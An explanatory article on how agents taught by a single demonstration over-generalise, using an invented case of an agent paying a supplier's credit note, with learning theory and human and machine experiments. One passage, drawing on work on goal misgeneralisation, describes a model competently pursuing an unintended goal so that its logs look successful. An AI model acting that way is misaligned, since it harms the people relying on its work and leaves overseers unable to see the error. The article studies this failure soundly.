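# Over-generalisation from a single example: when a behaviour taught once is applied where it fails

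## What can go wrong when a system is taught by one example

Over-generalisation from a single example happens when a system learns a behaviour from one worked instance of a task and then applies it in a situation that looks similar but requires something else. The problem arises in programming by demonstration, which *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) describes as a user performing a task while the system records the interactions and turns the recording into a reusable procedure. The method is attractive because the user needs no programming knowledge and does not have to put a precise specification into words. But the lack of a specification also causes the problem, because a good one would list the cases in which the procedure applies, while a recording contains only one case. The learner is now often an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools or a computer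 interface over many steps.

### An invented case

In an invented example, a bookkeeper at a small firm starts a recorder in March and shows an agent how to handle a supplier's bill. The bookkeeper opens the supplier's email, saves the attached invoice in a folder called "March", copies the amount of 1,656.25 euros into the bank's payment form and pays. The agent now has one demonstration of the task. In April the same supplier sends an invoice for 900 euros and a credit note for 1,656.25 euros for the March goods, which the firm has returned.

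Revenue's *Credit notes*, a guidance page from the Irish tax authority, defines a credit note as a document in which a supplier records a discount or reduction in the price it originally invoiced. The bookkeeper would file it and pay nothing, since the supplier now owes the firm money. But in the data that software reads, a credit note closely resembles a bill. OpenPeppol's *Peppol International (PINT) model for Billing*, a specification for exchanging electronic invoices, gives the amounts on a credit note the same plus or minus sign as those on the invoice it cancels. A document type code of 381 instead of 380 indicates that the recipient should book them in reverse. OpenPeppol's field list for credit notes also includes an "Amount due for payment", a due date and a bank account. The sum in the invented case comes from another version of the standard, in which OpenPeppol gives an example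 invoice and the credit note that corrects it, both with a payable amount of 1,656.25 euros.

The agent's behaviour in April depends on the program it learned from the March recording. "Program" here means whatever the system keeps from the lesson and reuses, in any form. A program is consistent if it reproduces every example seen so far, and all five programs below reproduce the March recording exactly.

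| Program | What it does with the credit note | What it does with the April invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: save the new attachment in "March", pay 1,656.25 euros | Files it in "March", pays 1,656.25 euros | Files it in "March", pays 1,656.25 euros |
| Fixed folder: save the new attachment in "March", pay the amount shown | Files it in "March", pays 1,656.25 euros | Files it in "March", pays 900 euros |
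| Pay everything: save the attachment in the current month's folder, pay the amount shown | Files it in "April", pays 1,656.25 euros | Files it in "April", pays 900 euros |
| Pay invoices: save any attachment in the current month's folder, pay only if it is an invoice | Files it in "April", pays nothing | Files it in "April", pays 900 euros |
| March only: during March, save and pay; otherwise do nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

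Only the "pay invoices" program does what the bookkeeper wants with both documents. Under "pay everything", the firm ends up having paid the supplier 3,312.50 euros for goods it no longer has. The recording fits both programs equally well, because the March attachment was both "a document from this supplier" and "an invoice". In April, for the first time, a document from the supplier is not an invoice. Such a difference between the situations seen in teaching and those met in use is called a distribution shift.

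Many programs can fit the same example. "March" might be the month printed on the invoice, the month it arrived or the month of payment, and the supplier's identity might or might not matter. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all programs it could in principle arrive at. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one program consistent with the example to another, and a prior is that preference written as probabilities. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same situation in trained neural networks. Two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well on the training data but differ on later data. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on random effects such as the parameters' starting values.

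Even the rule "pay invoices" is incomplete. OpenPeppol also lets a supplier cancel a bill with a negative invoice, which keeps the type code 380 but reverses the sign of the amounts. A program that checked only the code would enter minus 1,656.25 euros in the payment form. The bookkeeper may never have thought about negative invoices, in which case the bookkeeper had not fully decided what the correct program should do either.

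### Content and scope

The table contains two kinds of mistakes. Filing an April invoice under "March" is an error of content, because the agent was right to act but kept a detail fixed that should have varied. Paying the credit note is an error of scope. A program's scope is the set of situations in which the teacher wants it used, and paying a credit note falls outside it, whatever the folder or amount.

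Research on recorded demonstrations runs into both problems. Liao (2026) describes the content problem in *Work2Skill*, a framework that turns recordings of desktop work into instructions for agents. Reusing a workflow requires separating its rules from details specific to the task. Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) describe the scope problem in *ValiAssist*, a system that uses a programming instructor's correction to one piece of AI-written student feedback to infer a rule for other students' submissions. They point out that an instructor's revision shows what should change, "but not when it should recur". An instructor may delete a hint because it gives away the answer, because it is wrong for that student's code, or because the course has not reached the topic, and the edited text can look the same in all three cases.

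*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable procedures for agents, defines such a procedure as S = (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C takes the agent's observations and current goal, and returns 1 if the procedure is appropriate and 0 otherwise. The policy π maps observations and the history so far to the next action. T determines when the procedure has finished, and R is the interface through which other software calls it. Errors of content (what the procedure does) lie mostly in π, and errors of scope (when it is applied) lie mostly in C.

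The tuple does not specify where the teacher wants the program used. Let W be the set of those situations, and let A be the set in which C returns 1. Over-generalisation, using a program outside its scope, happens in situations that are in A but not in W, and under-generalisation, failing to use a program inside its scope, happens in situations that are in W but not in A. One program can do both. For example, an agent might pay credit notes from this supplier and also ignore the supplier's invoices whenever they come from a new email address.

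The line between content and scope depends on how the task is defined. "Pay invoices" places a condition inside the steps, so paying a credit note could be described as faulty content in a larger program called "handle this supplier's mail". One practical solution is to judge each action separately. An action that should not have happened at all is an error of scope, while a wrong detail in an action that should have happened is an error of content. By this test, "pay everything" files the credit note correctly but over-generalises the payment.

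The distinction also matters for testing. Using the April invoice as a held-out task (one not used in teaching) exposes the fixed folder at once, but a program that learned "pay everything" handles that invoice correctly. A hundred more invoices would not expose the missing condition, so the tester has to include something that the program should leave alone.

### Telling over-generalisation from other failures

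Literal copying means carrying over a detail of the demonstration, such as a date or a file name, that should have changed. The replay program copies both the folder and the amount, and overpays the April invoice by 756.25 euros. This is the standard weakness of macros, which record steps and play them back exactly. *Programming By Example (Introduction)*, a survey article from the research community that set out to improve on macros, calls them brittle because they stop working if the slightest detail of the context changes. The failure in the invented case is worse because the program keeps working and pays the wrong sum.

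A program that is too specific to its example can be made more general by removing details. *Programming By Example (Introduction)* describes ToonTalk, a programming language in the form of a video game, which generalises this way because a program with less detail fits more situations. But the learner has to know which details to remove. In the invoice case, removing "March" lets the program file April's documents properly, while removing "invoice" makes it pay credit notes. The article also warns that more intelligent systems risk making unwanted generalisations.

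A system can also go wrong by treating a detail of the example as a condition for acting. Reusing "March" as a folder name is literal copying, but if the system takes "March" to be the only month when the task should run, it under-generalises and leaves the April invoice unpaid.

These failures differ from plain inability, as when an agent cannot open the attachment or gets stuck on the bank's redesigned login page. Shah and colleagues draw this distinction for trained models. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, for instance by rewording the prompt or training it a little further. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits a different goal. Their cases involve training on many examples or giving ten in a prompt,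 rather than one demonstration, but the test does not depend on the number. If adding "a credit note is not a bill" to the agent's instructions makes it file the credit note and pay nothing, it already had the ability but had not learned that it should pay only bills.

Shah and colleagues argue that competently pursuing the wrong goal can be much worse than breaking down. An agent that gets stuck leaves a bill unpaid and a visible error, whereas one that mistakenly pays a credit note leaves a log in which every step succeeded.

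Negative transfer is a related but stricter term. It applies only when a system does worse on a new task with earlier experience than without it, so establishing it requires a comparison with an untaught system. If an agent with no March recording would have read the credit note and asked what to do, the lesson did harm. If that agent would have paid it too, the payment is still wrong but cannot be attributed to the lesson.

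### Where a taught program resides

The same lesson can end up in several forms, and the form determines where the scope sits and who can inspect it.

Code is the most explicit way to store a taught behaviour, because a reader can see whether the script checks the document type. A stored record is less explicit. The agent keeps the recording, or a note of the solved case, and looks it up when a new case seems similar. Jiang and colleagues separate such memories from procedures because a memory encodes what happened and a procedure encodes how to act. The similarity measure used to retrieve the record then serves as the scope condition. Since a credit note is very similar to an invoice, the agent may retrieve an invoice record when handling a credit note.

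A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent stores and loads for later tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as having "bounded scope" and covering when to act as well as how. In the open format described in Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with a text file that opens with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. It reads the body, which contains the steps and any notes on edge cases, after it has decided to activate the skill. The description can be up to 1,024 characters long in the open format, and up to 200 in *How to create custom skills*, Anthropic's help page for its Claude models. So the agent first decides whether a skill applies from its name and a short description. A warning about credit notes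 in the body can still prevent the payment, but only if the agent treats it as a reason to stop something it has already begun.

An example can also go straight into the prompt, the text that a language model receives with each request. In-context learning is the model's use of such examples without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The person who writes the prompt decides when the lesson applies. Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude in Chrome* describes a similar use of browser recordings. Claude turns a recording into a shortcut with a name, a prompt that describes what the user did, and a starting address. As long as the user picks the shortcut from a menu, a person still decides when it applies. But users can also schedule shortcuts, and one that processes documents every month would then run without anyone looking at that month's documents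 first.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. *RLVF* (2024) describes a method that expands a single piece of verbal feedback into a set of training data, and it treats over-generalisation to prompts where the feedback does not apply as a problem that must be actively prevented. The changed weights contain no written condition for when the lesson applies, so someone has to test the model on cases inside and outside the intended scope to find out.

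### Products that learn from one recording

Until recently this was mainly a concern for researchers and people who wrote macros, but companies now invite ordinary users to teach a task by doing it once. Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, announced a "teach and repeat" method that lets Google's browser agent learn plans for similar tasks after one showing. Sood (2026), in *Forget prompts*, reported that Anthropic introduced skill recording in its Cowork application in July 2026. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* offers the same for its Codex agent and gives the example of filing an expense, a task similar to paying an invoice. Both OpenAI and Anthropic know that a recording leaves things out. OpenAI advises users to say beforehand which inputs might vary and to add hidden preferences and decision points afterwards. Anthropic suggests talking during the recording, so that Claude also has the user's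 reasons for skipping a step or choosing between two options. This helps with anything the user has in mind at the time, but less with the credit note, which was not on the screen in March and which the bookkeeper had no reason to mention.

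## What theory says one example can settle

The March recording fitted five programs, but a working system has to choose among far more. Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021), in *SYNGUAR*, counted the candidates for a program synthesiser, a tool that writes a program from a few inputs and their correct outputs. The task was to find the first four words in a line of text and put commas between them. The first example turned "0E-E 2 u7kuZ85" into "0E,E,2,u7kuZ85", and about 10^42 programs in the tool's language do that. After a second example, the tool chose a program that takes the first two characters of any line as the first word, because in both examples the first separator came after two characters. After nine examples it was still overfitting, meaning its program reproduced the examples but failed on other lines.

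### How many examples a guarantee takes

Each new example rules out the programs that give a different output for it. In the word-splitting task, twelve examples reduced the number of consistent programs from about 10^42 to 18, though the tool's counts are upper limits. The second example left only about one program in 10^22, while the fifth removed none.

To work out how many further examples would be enough, Wang and colleagues use a formula that Blumer and colleagues published in 1987:

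m > (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of programs still in the hypothesis space, m is the number of further examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. The user chooses ε, the share of future cases on which a program may be wrong, and δ, the acceptable risk that the chosen program is wrong more often than that.

The formula comes from bounding the chance that some bad program, meaning one that is wrong on more than a share ε of all cases, gets every example right. A bad program gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With |H| candidates, the chance that at least one bad program gets all m examples right is therefore below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be smaller than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

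The table below applies it with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, which gives the user 98% confidence of getting a program that is right on at least 95% of cases.

| Examples seen | Programs still consistent | Further random examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | about 10^20 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | about 10^12 | about 630 |
| 4 | 304,128 | 331 |
| 6 | 864 | 214 |
| 8 | 144 | 178 |
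| 12 | 18 | 137 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the count, a hypothesis space ten times as large requires only about 46 more examples at these settings. But the logarithm also limits how much narrowing the field helps. With only two candidates left, the formula still requires 93 examples. If the learner gets a single random example to choose between those two, the lowest error rate the formula can guarantee is 460%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

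SynGuar, the procedure that Wang and colleagues built on this formula, keeps requesting examples while the count is falling fast and then draws the remaining number in one batch. The word-splitting task took 12 examples and then 137 more, for a total of 149. They tested SynGuar on two synthesisers, counting a program as correct only if it was equivalent to the intended one. On 16 text-editing tasks, such as changing a date format, the first synthesiser wrote the correct program for 14 in every one of 32 runs when it had the guarantee. With four random examples instead, it did so for none of the 16, though about a third of its individual runs (176 of 512) produced a correct program. On 59 tasks from a public benchmark, the second synthesiser solved 53 with the guarantee and 36 with only the few examples supplied with each task.

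The versions with the guarantee used 197 and 357 examples on average, more than anyone would record of one task. The researchers generated these examples by running a known correct program on random inputs, but a user who already had that program would not need to teach anything.

The formula gives a number of examples that is enough, but a learner may need far fewer. The formula has to cover a learner that picks any consistent program, however odd, and it counts programs separately even when they differ only in code and behave the same. So the runs that succeeded with four examples do not contradict it. But those examples could not show which runs had succeeded, because the programs from the other two thirds of runs fitted their four examples just as well.

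The results also bear on scope, because a scope is often a condition, such as "pay only if the document is an invoice". Allowing conditions makes the hypothesis space much larger. For one benchmark task, 213 examples were enough to return a program without conditions, while a program with one condition took about 1,300 and one with two took about 2,400. Wang and colleagues therefore let their second synthesiser try programs without conditions first and add a condition only when no simpler program fits. This saves examples but is risky for a learner with one recording. Because "pay everything" has no condition and "pay invoices" has one, a learner that prefers the simpler consistent program would choose "pay everything" and pay credit notes too.

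### When future cases differ from the examples

The guarantee concerns the average error, so a rule can satisfy it and still fail on every case of one kind. If credit notes make up 2% of a supplier's documents, the rule "pay everything" has an error rate of 2% and passes the 5% test, even though it mishandles every credit note.

The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the same mix of cases that the program will later face. Wang and colleagues state this condition, and their guarantee holds for any mix that stays the same. Suppose the firm starts returning a lot of goods, and credit notes rise from 2% of the supplier's documents to 30%. The error rate of "pay everything" then rises to 30% too. The guarantee covered only the earlier mix, so this result doesn't contradict it.

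Part of the guarantee still holds if one knows how much the mix of cases can change. A program's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is. If no kind becomes more than three times as common, and the program's error rate on each kind stays the same, the overall error rate can at most triple, from 5% to 15%. But if a kind of case that was missing from the original mix appears, it has become infinitely more common, and the formula sets no limit on the overall error rate.

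Even if future cases come from the same distribution as the example, one example can miss most of the kinds of case that matter. A kind that makes up 5% of future use has a 95% chance of being absent from one random example. It takes 14 random examples before that kind is more likely than not to have appeared, because 0.95^14 is about 0.49, and 77 before the chance of missing it falls below 2%. If the work contains several unusual kinds of case, a single example can show at most one of them.

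The bookkeeper also chose the day and the document for the demonstration, and someone who wants to show how to pay a bill opens an ordinary bill. That makes the recording clear, but it also makes unusual documents even less likely to appear than in a random draw.

### Why correct uses never refute too wide a scope

More recordings of the same sort might not help. A positive example is a situation inside the scope, and a negative example is one the teacher has marked as outside it. A hundred more paid invoices would all be positive examples, and "pay everything" would still fit them. Positive examples will eventually rule out a scope that is too narrow, but they cannot rule out one that contains the true scope and more.

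Gold turned this observation into a theorem in 1967, in a model of how a child might learn a grammar from hearing correct sentences. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes the model as a game. An adversary picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known collection and lists its strings one at a time. It can list them in any order and repeat them, but every string must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses the language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Scopes can take the place of languages, since any situation can be written as a string.

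Gold's impossible case is a chain of finite languages, each contained in the next, together with the infinite language that contains them all. The adversary lists the smallest language and repeats its strings until the learner guesses it, which the learner must do at some point because that language might be the target. The adversary then adds the strings of the second language, waits for the learner to guess that, and continues up the chain. Every string of the infinite language is eventually listed, but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that guessed the infinite language early would avoid this, but it would be wrong whenever the target was one of the finite languages, and no later string would contradict its guess.

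*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes the result as ruling out "essentially any interesting collection" of languages that contains an infinite one. But the result applies a severe standard. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, a thesis on learning grammar from text, points out that the learner has to succeed on every possible order of presentation, "no matter how bizarre or misleading". The observation behind the theorem still applies to real teachers, who are not adversaries. If an endless supply of positive examples cannot contradict too wide a scope, one positive example cannot either.

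Negative examples remove the difficulty. Gold showed that a learner given both positive and negative examples can identify any language from a collection that can be put in a numbered list. The learner always guesses the first language on the list that agrees with every example so far, and an example eventually contradicts each wrong language listed before the right one. For the bookkeeper's agent, one credit note marked "do not pay" rules out "pay everything".

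Richer positive examples can also help. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues extended Gold's model by pairing each string with a trace of the computation by which a machine accepts it. With these traces, languages at every level of the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of formal languages by complexity, became identifiable. A screen recording resembles a trace, but it misses the step that matters here, the bookkeeper's glance at the word "invoice" before paying, because a glance involves no click.

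### The price of choosing the smallest scope

A learner with only positive examples can guard against over-generalising by preferring small scopes to large ones. In 1980 Angluin worked out when this is enough. Her condition, as Kalavasis and colleagues state it, is that every language in the collection has a finite set of telltale strings. A set of strings from a language is telltale if no proper subset of that language in the collection contains all of them. Once the learner has seen a language's telltale strings, it can guess that language without risk that the true language is a narrower one.

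Suppose the agent considers only three scopes: March invoices, all invoices, and all documents from the supplier. One March invoice and one April invoice are telltale for "all invoices", because the only narrower scope, March invoices, excludes the April one. A credit note that the bookkeeper pays is telltale for "all documents". An agent that always chooses the smallest scope consistent with its examples will therefore never pay a credit note unless it has seen the bookkeeper pay one.

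Choosing the smallest consistent scope can cause under-generalisation. After the March recording alone, that scope is "March invoices", so the agent leaves the April invoice unpaid. If the hypothesis space also contains narrower scopes, such as "invoices for 1,656.25 euros", the agent acts on even fewer invoices. If every single document counts as a possible scope, the smallest one is the document in the recording, and the agent has learned nothing it can reuse.

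The cautious learner also fails on some collections. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) gives one made up of an infinite set and every version of it that lacks exactly one member. Any finite list of examples from the full set also fits a version that lacks some member not yet seen, so the full set has no telltale examples. Rules with exceptions often have this structure. "Pay every invoice" and "pay every invoice except those from the supplier we are suing" fit the same evidence until that supplier sends an invoice.

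A learner can also stay inside the scope without identifying its boundary. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed Gold's task so that the learner has to produce new strings from the language instead of identifying it. They proved that, for any numbered list of candidate languages, an algorithm can produce only correct strings after some finite time. But it may leave out much of the language. For example, if the language contains all strings, an algorithm that produces only strings of even length makes no mistakes but omits every string of odd length.

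Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most collections, a large class of language models, including those that predict the next word piece, cannot achieve both validity and full coverage from positive examples alone. With negative examples, it becomes possible for every numbered list. Kleinberg and Wei, in *Language Generation and Identification from Partial Enumeration*, note that an algorithm can still produce a share of the language that does not shrink to zero. These results describe what happens after arbitrarily many examples, so they guarantee nothing after one. They also apply to algorithms that choose which cases to produce, whereas an agent in an accounts office has to respond to every document that arrives. If it fails to handle a bill, someone else must notice and pay it.

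### Relying on what the learner already believes

People often learn a task from one example, so there must be ways around these limits. One is a strong prior. If the learner is already nearly certain that people pay invoices and do not pay credit notes, it only has to learn from the March recording that the task is paying bills.

Under Bayes' rule, a learner updates the odds between two programs by multiplying them by how much more probable the example is under one than under the other. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of "pay invoices" over "pay everything", and both programs make the March recording equally probable. The recording rules out every program that would have done something else in March, but the odds between these two stay at 99 to 1. When programs make the one example equally probable, the choice between them depends on the prior.

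The objection to relying on priors is that no prior is right everywhere. This follows from a result that machine-learning theorists call "no free lunch". If ten kinds of document, including credit notes, do not appear in the recording, and each may or may not be in scope, then 2^10, or 1,024, different scopes agree with what the agent has seen. Half of them include credit notes. If all 1,024 are equally likely, the chance that the agent should pay a credit note is one half, whatever the recording showed. Averaged over every possible target, every learner does only as well as guessing on cases it has not seen.

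This average is a poor guide to practice, because offices do not choose their rules at random, but it shows that success from one example depends on the learner's prior. When a learner generalises correctly, its prior matched the world, and the same prior will fail where the world is different. For example, two bookkeepers who mean different things by the folder name "March" could make identical recordings and want different programs, so no prior can serve both.

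Wang and colleagues make a similar point about program synthesisers. Many synthesisers prefer short programs or learn from earlier tasks which programs to rank highly, as a later section describes. These methods help, but they add assumptions about the target that the examples don't contain. Without such assumptions, a synthesiser is unlikely to generalise from two to four examples.

### A teacher who chooses the example

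Examples can also carry more information when someone chooses them to be informative. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) measure how few examples a helpful teacher needs. For each concept in a class, they find the shortest list of labelled examples that rules out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of this list for the concept that is hardest to teach. They assume nothing about how the learner chooses among concepts consistent with the examples, which prevents the teacher and the learner from agreeing on a secret code.

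In some classes the teaching dimension is one, because each concept has a case that belongs to no other concept. If the agent's possible scopes were invoices only, credit notes only and payment reminders only, the March recording would settle which one was meant. The invented case is harder because its possible scopes contain one another, so an ordinary case belongs to several at once.

The number of examples needed can grow quickly when a rule may have exceptions. Suppose there are 100 kinds of document, and the candidates are one rule that applies to all of them and 100 rules that each leave out a different kind. To teach the rule without exceptions, the teacher must show all 100 kinds, because each example eliminates only one alternative. Goldman and Kearns also prove that if the learner knows in advance that there is exactly one exception, one example is enough, provided it is a negative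 example that shows the exception itself. An ordinary demonstration would eliminate only one of the 100 remaining candidates.

Many practical scopes combine several conditions, such as "the document is an invoice and the amount is positive". Goldman and Kearns found the exact number of examples needed to teach rules of this form, which join yes-or-no features with "and". If the rule depends on some of the features but not all, the teacher needs two positive examples plus one negative example for each feature that matters. The two positive examples agree on the features that matter and differ on all the others, which shows that the others are irrelevant. Each negative example changes one relevant feature, which shows that the rule depends on it.

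For the bookkeeper, this means four examples. Two are invoices with positive amounts that differ in every other feature, including the month and the supplier if neither matters. The other two are a credit note and an invoice with a negative amount, each marked "do not pay" and otherwise identical to a payable invoice. No shorter list works for every consistent learner. If the rule depends on every feature, the teacher needs only one positive example but still needs a negative example for each feature, so a single demonstration never determines a rule of this kind by itself.

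A limit on a number is easier to teach. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of learning a threshold on a line, such as the largest invoice an agent may pay without approval. With n random examples, the error falls roughly as 1/n. If the learner can choose which cases to ask about, it falls roughly as 1/2^n. After ten examples, the error is about 10% with random cases and 0.1% with chosen ones. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one on each side of it. If the limit is 5,000 euros and invoices are in whole euros, these would be an invoice for 5,000 that the agent may pay and one for 5,001 that it must pass on.

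All of this assumes that the teacher knows which concepts the learner is considering. The bookkeeper would show a credit note only after suspecting that the agent might pay one. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the smallest set of examples is computationally intractable in general, even for a teacher who has the complete list of candidate concepts.

### When missing cases count as evidence

Positive examples can be evidence against too wide a scope without contradicting it. If the bookkeeper paid any document from the supplier, a demonstration might well have shown a credit note or a reminder, so the fact that it showed an invoice is some evidence that only invoices count. The size principle makes this idea exact. Among the scopes that fit the examples, the smaller ones gain probability, and they gain more with each further example.

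Suppose a supplier has sent 100 documents, 10 of which are invoices. The narrow scope contains only the invoices, and the wide scope contains all 100 documents. The teacher draws an example at random from the true scope, and it is an invoice. The probability of drawing that particular invoice was 1 in 10 under the narrow scope and 1 in 100 under the wide one. If the learner thought both scopes equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow scope. Three such draws, with replacement, would make the odds 1,000 to 1.

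The learner can add up the probabilities of all the scopes that contain a new case, instead of committing to one scope. A credit note belongs only to the wide scope, so the probability that it should be paid is 1 in 11 after one example and 1 in 1,001 after three. These results also depend on the prior. A learner that began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the wide scope would still favour it by 10 to 1 after one example, but would favour the narrow scope by 10 to 1 after three.

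The principle is much weaker when the exception is rare. If 95 of the 100 documents are invoices and 5 are credit notes, one example shifts the odds towards the invoices-only scope by a factor of just 100/95, or about 1.05. Reaching odds of 50 to 1 takes 77 examples. It also takes 77 examples to be 98% sure of seeing a kind of case that makes up 5% of the total, because both calculations depend on the probability of seeing no credit notes by chance. One example can therefore be strong evidence against a scope that is ten times too large, but it is very weak evidence against one that is only slightly too large, and a scope that mistakenly includes paying credit notes may well be only slightly too large.

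The calculation assumes what psychologists call strong sampling, in which the teacher draws the example at random from inside the scope. Suppose instead that the bookkeeper opened whichever document was on top of the pile and then handled it correctly. The probability that it was an invoice was 10 in 100 whatever the scope, so the recording is equally likely under both scopes and the odds don't change. This is weak sampling, and the size principle has no effect under it.

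A recording made to show "how I pay a bill" falls between strong and weak sampling. The bookkeeper chose an example from inside the scope, as strong sampling assumes, but chose a typical one instead of a random one. If people nearly always demonstrate with ordinary invoices, a recording would probably contain no credit notes whether or not the scope includes them, and a learner that treats their absence as strong evidence will become too cautious. The next section describes word-learning experiments that test whether people draw this kind of inference.

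Repeated examples raise a similar problem, because the odds reach 1,000 to 1 only if the three draws are independent. Three invoices that the bookkeeper pays on the same morning, from one batch of post, may be closer to a single draw, which would keep the odds nearer 10 to 1.

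## How many examples people, language models and robots need

### What people infer from one example

People narrow the scope of a new word when they see several examples that are alike. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) showed this by teaching invented words to 22 students, who were helping a puppet frog pick out the objects it wanted. In some trials the students saw one labelled photograph, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", and in others they saw three. They then picked the other feps from 24 photographs, which included two more Dalmatians, two dogs of other breeds, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used peppers and trucks.

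Xu and Tenenbaum repeated the experiment with children aged three and four, using toys. In the last version, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked whether each was a fep. The table shows how often people applied the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Learners and examples | Same narrow kind (Dalmatians) | Same everyday kind (other dogs) | Same broad kind (other animals) |
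|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three of one narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Adults who saw one Dalmatian called a "fep" applied the word to other breeds 76% of the time, which would be over-generalising if "fep" meant only Dalmatians. After seeing two more Dalmatians called "feps", they almost stopped doing this, although those examples were also consistent with "fep" meaning any dog. When the three examples were dogs of different breeds, the figure rose to 91%.

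The size principle predicts this pattern. If the adults' percentages are read as probabilities, the two extra Dalmatians shifted the odds by a factor of about 17, or about 4 for each one. The principle predicts that shift if people assume there are four times as many dogs as Dalmatians. The actual ratio is far higher in the world, but only two to one in the test photographs.

The children's experiment also showed that hearing the word three times does not explain why three examples work better. In the one-example group, the experimenter picked up the same toy three times and named it each time, yet the children applied the word more widely than those who saw three toys. For the bookkeeper, recording three different invoices would therefore be more useful than recording the same invoice three times.

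Psychologists disagree about why the effect occurs. Spencer, Perone and colleagues argue that it also fits accounts based on memory, in which how widely people generalise depends on how varied the examples and their contexts are, and on whether people see the examples together or one after another. If recordings are made weeks apart, the gap makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian learner that remembers everything, but in a memory account it could change how widely the learner generalises.

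Participants relied on a lot of earlier learning to interpret the single example. Adults almost never picked a vegetable or a vehicle when the example was an animal, so they had ruled out most possible meanings before the experiment began. They also extended the word to other dogs much more often than children did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that speakers usually name things at the level of "dog". That assumption works for most nouns, but it would mislead someone learning a dog breeder's vocabulary.

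### One character, with 30 alphabets or five behind it

Researchers can vary what a machine learns before it sees its one example, but they can't change what an adult has already learned. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum varied what models learned beforehand in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), using Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. In each test, a person or model saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from the same alphabet. Guessing is wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and could perhaps have done better, because they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

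The researchers' own model made errors 3.3% of the time. It represents a character as a small program for moving a pen, made of strokes, parts of strokes and the ways strokes join. Given one image, it searches for programs that could have drawn it, then scores how well those programs could have produced each of the 20 candidates. Before the test, it had learned from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets which strokes are common and how much a character varies between drawings.

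The researchers then retrained the models on only five alphabets, using two different sets of five. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) added a prototypical network in their progress report, *The Omniglot challenge*. This is a neural network trained by meta-learning, which means training on many small learning problems to get better at new ones.

| Learner | Error with 30 alphabets | Error with 5 alphabets (two sets) |
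|---|---|---|
| Pen-stroke model | 3.3% | 4.3%, 4.0% |
| Ordinary image network | 13.5% | 24.0%, 22.3% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.8%, 29.3% |

Every learner in the table got one example of each new character, but the amount of earlier learning varied. With less of it, the prototypical network made more than twice as many errors. The pen-stroke model's error rate hardly rose, because its designers had built in much of what the networks had to learn from data. When they restricted the model to characters made of a single stroke, its error rate rose to 14.0%. A good prior can therefore come from data or from a designer, but not from the single example.

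The error rate also depends on what the learner has to tell apart. The prototypical network made only 4.0% errors on another version of the task, where the alternatives came from different alphabets and the network had trained on 4,800 kinds of character, many of them rotated copies. Similarly, an invoice is much easier to tell from a holiday photograph than from a credit note. These networks are several years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the comparison between 30 alphabets and five still shows what the background training contributed.

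Recognising a character is also easier than knowing how far it can vary. When researchers asked neural networks to draw new examples of a character they had seen once, some produced shapes that varied too much to be plausible and others produced near copies, errors that correspond to over-generalisation and under-generalisation. Human judges could tell the pen-stroke model's drawings from people's only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

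### Why children stop saying "Tom laughed me"

Children over-generalise even after hearing many examples. English speakers say both "the water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water", and some children extend the pattern to "Mom laughed the baby". They later stop, although adults rarely correct such errors systematically. Gold's theorem makes it puzzling that they stop, because correct sentences alone never contradict a rule that allows too much.

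Linguists have proposed two kinds of indirect evidence that people don't use a form. In preemption, a child hears "she made him laugh" where "she laughed him" would have expressed the same thing, and can conclude that people don't use the shorter form. In entrenchment, every ordinary use of "laugh", including "he laughed", counts against the unheard form. Researchers struggle to separate the two in studies of people, because every preempting sentence is also an ordinary use of the verb, and nobody has a record of everything a given person has heard.

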